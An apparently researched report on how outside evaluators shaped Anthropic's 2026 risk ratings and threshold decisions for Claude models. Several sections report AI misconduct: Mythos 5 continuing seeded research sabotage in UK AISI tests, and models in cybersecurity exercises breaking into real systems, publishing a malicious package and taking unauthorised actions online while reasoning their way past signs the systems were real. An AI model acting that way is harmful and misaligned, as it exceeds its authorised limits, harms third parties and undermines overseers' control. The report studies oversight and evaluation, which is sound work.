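Human judgement mattered more for CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that expert graders in one trial of Mythos Preview found no plan that was both credible and heavily dependent on the model's help. Anthropic decided that the model was below CB-2 because it was weak at strategic judgement and open-ended scientific reasoning, and poor at sorting good hypotheses from bad ones.

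Anthropic relied on that decision again in May for Claude Opus 4.8, so the earlier experts' findings supported a decision about a model those experts had not tested. Anthropic ran only automated weapons tests on Opus 4.8, with no red-teaming or uplift trials, because it considered the model weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was weaker on most of the tests, but it scored slightly higher on one measure of predicting how RNA sequences behave (0.786 against 0.768) and much higher on one of the five criteria in SecureBio's DNA-screening test.

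For Mythos 5, Anthropic used human experts again, and their findings were more worrying. In one exercise, six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans and ranked two of the generalist teams above all three plant disease teams. They estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

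With only six teams, luck could explain the order. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. But specialists should normally beat generalists in their own field, so even a tie would be a reason for concern. Anthropic reported no comparison group without Claude, so it is hard to know how much of the specialists' usual advantage the model removed.

Anthropic called this exercise the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might have CB-2 abilities. It also cited the views of internal and external red-teamers, and a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics in which the model predicted whether modified virus shells would assemble. Several experts said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Outsiders therefore helped produce all three main pieces of evidence for crossing the threshold.

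They also helped produce the evidence against it. Five teams of three people used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Red-teamers found that the model rarely had original ideas and sometimes carried on with a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic gave these weaknesses more weight, and also argued that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in tests.

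Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It then added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research, and set up a programme to give vetted researchers access. Anthropic said it introduced these restrictions because it was concerned about the test results. It might have introduced some of them anyway, but without the outside work it would have had much less evidence of a problem.

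### "Significantly help" becomes "functionally substitute"

Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2 on May 26, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. The table compares the two versions.

| | Before May 26 | From May 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" people make and use a weapon | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
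| How much of the work | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole process from design to deployment, where it would otherwise require a leading specialist |
| Possible harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic described the change as a clarification of what it had always meant. It believed its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. On its policy page, Anthropic wrote instead that it "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely.

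Critics thought Anthropic had made the threshold harder to cross and should have said so. A shortage of leading specialists is only one obstacle to making a new weapon, and a government programme might succeed with competent scientists who are not among the world's best. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepted replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring every other route.

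The critics are right about the kind of help that counts, but the new threshold is easier to cross in one respect, because it covers weapons as harmful as COVID-19. The old wording covered only far more harmful ones.

Mythos 5's rating may have depended on the rewording. Anthropic wrote in June that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the old description of a model that had crossed CB-2. To place the model below the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19, or that the model was less useful to teams with moderate resources. In its August Risk Report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic again accepted that its models might provide significant uplift, but placed them below the new threshold.

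The new wording also changes what an outside tester has to show. Under the old version, a trial in which Claude made expert teams much more likely to succeed could have put a model over the threshold. Now Anthropic can accept the same result and argue that the model is still under the threshold because it made good scientists faster without replacing anyone. The crop exercise became more relevant because it compared generalists directly with specialists, but it tested only part of the process that the new threshold covers.

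A different answer on CB-2 might not have changed much in practice, because Fable 5 already had the new biology filters and the ASL-3 protections that Williams and Freund list as Anthropic's commitment at this threshold.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

UK AISI had already found something worrying about Mythos 5 before its release. Testers gave the model transcripts in which it appeared to have begun sabotaging research, then let it continue. It carried on with the sabotage more often than earlier models had. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had written the first steps themselves, and it left its rating for misalignment at "very low". (In the system card's opening summary it called the risk "low", apparently by mistake.)

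The rating changed two months later in Anthropic's second Risk Report, which was published on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company now rated the risk from misalignment "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic had disclosed three of these incidents on July 30. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information as an exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the test environment had left the connection open by mistake. The models then broke into real systems. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

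UK AISI reported another incident on August 4. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In all these tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do.

Anthropic gave the incidents as its reason for changing the rating, and the timing supports this. It disclosed them after the period covered by the Risk Report but before publishing the report. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. By its own account, Anthropic would probably have kept the old rating if the incidents had not come to light. Its other published decisions don't include such a clear statement of what it would have done otherwise.

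The decision also seems to have been close. Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the report with internal records, and it published the model's review. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

The incidents may not have been necessary. Anthropic's argument in the report includes a separate claim that misalignment someone creates on purpose poses a "low" risk. Mowshowitz pointed out that the overall risk can hardly be lower than one of its parts, so Anthropic should have chosen "low" in any case. He was inclined to call the risk "medium", and noted that the ratings seem to have no strict definitions. His objection bears more on what Anthropic should have concluded than on what it would have done, since the company believed that the same argument supported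 "very low".

### Does an accident count as an outside finding?

The incident UK AISI reported should count as an outside finding, because the institute tested the model and noticed what it had done, even though it may have set out to measure something else.

In the three incidents from July, by contrast, an outside company built the tests, but Anthropic discovered what had happened by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, noted that this search began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then the earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. The outside company's mistake showed how Claude behaves on the real internet, but nothing Anthropic has published suggests that the company noticed.

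UK AISI's report was probably not the only reason the rating changed, because Anthropic had three other serious incidents, including one with the same model. It is harder to say whether the report would have been enough without them. Anthropic referred only to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" and did not say how much each one mattered. The phrase could even include OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's search. Outsiders therefore had a large part in the change, but only UK AISI contributed a tester's finding in the usual sense.

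On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later judged the incidents more severely, concluding that the models had been reckless and had used biased reasoning to justify continuing. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

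This makes the remark about "very low" look less convincing than it did in August. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this serious. The company also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that it had missed in its first search. It has agreed to let METR investigate all four, with access to staff and transcripts, for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic planned to assess the UK AISI incident separately.

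The incidents also changed how outsiders test Claude. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under stricter conditions. Testers must now isolate the test environment from the internet by default and check the isolation before each evaluation. They must also tell the model exactly which systems it may attack and monitor it as it works so they can stop it. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the testers to decide whether they could reliably stop a model that exceeds the test's limits.

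### A gap in Anthropic's own filters

Anthropic also changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons because it discovered the eleven-month gap in which its biological filters did not run on its human feedback platforms. Outside testing had little to do with this change. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, and that contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with the models in that time.

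Anthropic used Claude to search the conversations, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. They found no clear misuse. But the company had not considered these platforms in its February report, and the discovery made it think other unknown gaps were more likely. It therefore corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low".

By then, government institutes and bug-bounty participants had spent months trying to get past the filters, but only where the filters were switched on, so their work could hardly have revealed this problem. Finding the gap would have required access to Anthropic's internal systems to check where it was using the filters.

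An outsider may still have helped Anthropic find the gap. In April 2026, the same month the gap closed, Anthropic received a tip that a few contractors had used a flaw in the same platforms to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was running without biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The tip might have led staff to examine the platforms more closely and find the larger gap, but no public source connects the two discoveries.

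Anthropic may have changed this rating before August. In the Opus 4.8 system card on May 28, it called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". Twelve days later, for Mythos 5, it wrote "low but still not negligible". Both times it cited the February report for its reasons, but only the May rating matched that report.

| Risk | February 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 | Main reason for any change |
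|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low | Very low | Low | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Automated research | Very low | Below the threshold; no rating given | Low | Unclear |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, later corrected to low | Low | Low | Gap in Anthropic's filters |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, but higher than for any earlier model | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change of rating |

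Sources disagree on whether the automated research rating has changed since February. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists it as unchanged at "low", with less confidence than before, but METR's review of the February report gave the rating then as "very low". If the rating did rise, METR's criticism in May may have been a cause. Anthropic also had its own reason to raise it, because its clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

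### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

In September, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. A group of outside critics examined the public evidence and agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but objected to how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

The critics' main complaint was that the decision depended on the judgement of very few people. By their reading, fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few participants, one cautious or generous expert could noticeably affect the result. Such tests are also slow, which will become a problem if models improve faster and companies have less time to test them. The critics noted that Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May.

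The critics also suspected that one automated test underestimated the model. On Dyno's RNA design task, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and up to a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Based on researchers' pay and the price of tokens, they estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 give this suspicion some support, because that model improved on most measures when it had 24 hours and twice as many tokens. But it could also read graded reports from earlier attempts, so the extra resources may not explain all of the improvement.

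The critics were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to examine for other risks, such as autonomy. The critics wanted someone independent to see the unpublished weapons data and ask follow-up questions before each major release, as SecureBio had done for a Risk Report. An outsider may have reviewed the data this way for Mythos 5.1 without Anthropic mentioning it. If nobody did, no independent reviewer could have challenged the decision before release, and the critics' own assessment came too late to influence it.

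METR published its disagreement with Anthropic about automated research by July's weaker models four days before Anthropic announced its next decision. Anthropic still tentatively judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the AI research threshold, so METR's doubts did not change the decision about this model. Claude Fable 5.2 appears to be the same model for general use, so the decision presumably covers it too.

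## What limits the weight of outside findings?

Outside testers have no right to test Claude and no power to change Anthropic's decisions about it. Anthropic can leave a tester out, as it did in September 2026 when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the model to the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Testers who get access can examine far more than they could in 2024, but governments rarely publish what they find about weapons. Anthropic also still chooses most of its testers and decides what to do about their results.

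### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic had earlier released Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without arranging new government tests, but it did not consider either a major advance.

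Anthropic gave no public reason for not submitting Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. In its launch announcement, it wrote that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access (quoted in Jones, 2026).

The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. In public, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

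Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent". He thought UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If so, American tests could not fully replace British ones. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such cases. According to The Next Web, he argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it may see foreign institutes with early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad.

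A possible explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. OpenAI could still have given GPT-6 Astra to UK AISI if the US review had finished in time.

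It is unclear when the White House first made this request, so it may not explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. The government was already involved in access decisions by then. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

UK AISI reportedly did not get to test a second Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second refusal within a month. The White House had dropped its request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four weeks later, but it is unclear whether UK AISI tested it first.

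It is hard to say whether UK AISI's absence affected the ratings for Mythos 5.1. The institute had found that the previous model, Mythos 5, was more willing than earlier models to continue sabotage, and had caught it taking unauthorised actions online. It was well placed to check whether the new model behaved better. But Anthropic had already raised its rating for misalignment to "low" and kept it there for Mythos 5.1, so another finding of the same kind might not have changed the rating. Other outsiders, including METR, also tested the model, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that METR's results were consistent with its own assessment of automated research.

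### How closely can testers look?

UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, but a critic argued in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the institute's access was probably "maximally shallow". The critic reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access, and noted that the company described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off. Testers who can't do this may find nothing dangerous, even if users with more time and newer techniques eventually do.

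This argument relies on what Anthropic left out, so it may be wrong about that particular test. The general worry was reasonable, though. Four months later, the American institute tested an upgraded version of the model, which did better on biology tasks once testers gave it software tools.

Access has improved a great deal since then. In 2025, both institutes received versions of Claude with and without the ASL-3 filters, along with internal documents. In 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. If the safeguards had been on, they might have blocked the exercise before this happened.

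The number of runs mattered too. If each run had the same 9-in-43 chance of going wrong, a tester with time for only five would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing unusual. If a model misbehaves in only one run out of 100, a tester who does 43 runs has about a 65% chance of missing it. A clean result from a few days of testing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no rare misbehaviour, even if the tester had good access.

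Organisations that review Anthropic's arguments have also gained access to unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for its spring 2026 reviews, METR had a draft of an internal review, five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But Jurkovic and colleagues had less to work with when they reviewed the August section on misalignment, and called their review "relatively lightweight".

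On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The six-person METR team works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

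In November, METR doubted that Anthropic's July models were still below the early warning threshold. It had published no such doubt about Claude Opus 4.6, which it reviewed with much less access. Deeper access may have contributed to the difference, but the July models were also more capable, so access may not be the main reason.

Outside reviews can also be slow. METR published its November review 16 weeks after July 15, the date to which its judgement applied, and by then Anthropic had released several newer models. Evaluators who work inside the company all year may be able to raise concerns before a decision is final. Access alone will not make their findings reliable, though. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to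 Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### What governments keep secret

UK AISI publishes some of its results. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It published its report on the Mythos 5 incident in August and another in October. But neither the British nor the American institute has published its findings on biological or chemical weapons for Opus 4, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

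The public knows least about the government tests most relevant to Anthropic's thresholds. The British institute has been most open about its tests of cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold. Cyber tests can still affect other ratings, as the Mythos 5 incident probably did.

The US nuclear security agency is even more secretive. It passes on only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic's executives can either trust its judgement or ignore it. This mattered most in 2025, when the ASL-3 threshold still covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Williams and Freund note that the company removed these weapons from its policy in February 2026 without explanation, perhaps because it now thinks they are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Anthropic could still act on a warning from the agency, but no threshold in the policy would require it to.

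There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of where Claude helps with a weapon would show an attacker what to ask and might reveal which steps governments consider hardest. SecureBio withholds such information from its own reports, and decides what to leave out using a set of requests that models should refuse and advice from academics, civil society and governments. Companies also have a commercial motive. Anthropic wrote in its post on evaluators that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power.

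Outside testers may see evidence that Anthropic withholds from the public. In 2025, the company promised the two government institutes a minimally redacted copy of its capability report on Opus 4. The institutes could therefore have challenged Anthropic's reasoning in private, and may have done so. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the company also asked METR whether the redactions in that year's pilot report on sabotage were appropriate.

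The case for hiding a tester's overall conclusion is weaker. An institute could state whether it thought a model needed stronger protection without describing a weapon. This might tell attackers which model to try, but Anthropic already reveals about as much when it announces that a model has crossed a weapons threshold. Private evaluators have found ways to be open about what they leave out. SecureBio tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, and METR's November study included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

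### Who chooses and pays the testers?

Anthropic chooses its contractors, pays many of them and decides whether to invite them back, so they have a reason not to upset it. They do not always give the answer it wants, however. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4, and METR has repeatedly criticised the company's arguments in public, sometimes while Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

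Evaluators have begun to adopt common standards to protect their independence. One of these, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, a member of the forum, helped write the standard and explains how it applies each part.

SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the company will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it must say so in its public report. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test and sometimes takes no money. It chooses its own methods and controls how it interprets and writes up the results.

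SecureBio has also added its own rules to make its tests harder to game. It keeps some tasks private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the tasks SecureBio has shared. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. Developers may not train on any of SecureBio's tests, and they receive only summary scores, so they cannot improve a model one question at a time. When it can publish safely, SecureBio releases its own report alongside the developer's, so readers do not have to rely on the developer's summary.

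These rules govern how a tester behaves once a company has invited it. They do not require Anthropic to invite anyone, provide the access a tester asks for, or choose the tester most likely to disagree. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should have relevant expertise, own no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR falls well short of real independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. He also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke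 any authority it gave METR.

Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its most serious disagreement with Anthropic. That disagreement suggests social ties have not stopped METR from criticising the company, although nobody can tell whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. His point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks when he promised to embed them. But bank supervisors represent regulators with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

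### The Trust's unused power

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could strengthen the position of outside reviewers. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. It had not used this power when Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August. Mowshowitz wrote that, in the Trust's place, he would at a minimum request a review next time. The Next Web listed an external review first among the things that could settle doubts about the report.

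METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report. The Trust probably did not request the first review, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, and the policy does not allow such a veto over formal reviews. It is unclear whether the Trust has asked for a review of any other part. Its members may have thought the existing work by METR and SecureBio was enough, but they would have had more control over a review they requested themselves.

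People also disagree about how much power the Trust has. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust's five members can choose and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. A critic replied in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The Trust should still be able to request a review, since the policy expressly allows it. The critic's doubts matter more if executives reject the reviewers' advice, because overruling the executives would take support from the board.

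### Does any law require Anthropic to listen?

No law appears to let an outside tester set or overturn one of Anthropic's ratings. The European code of practice comes closest to giving testers a formal role, because companies that sign it must tell regulators whether and how outside evaluators influenced a release. Williams and Freund say that frameworks like Anthropic's informed laws including California's SB-53. That law requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, but the companies write these themselves.

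In the United States, government testing still depends largely on agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government had updated its agreement with Anthropic. In June, President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing system, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. By early August, officials were finalising a security review for models whose developers do not release the weights, but TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) found it unclear how they would enforce the review. In October, the president's AI task force told developers they must report security incidents,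 which gives the government more information but gives testers no say over a release.

A government can still act on a finding that doesn't change a model's safety rating. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce raised concerns that users could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government restricted exports of both models. Anthropic suspended them for all users, although it described the problem as only a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and offered American officials more early access. Neither model's safety rating changed, but the government could control exports whether or not Anthropic agreed about the risk.
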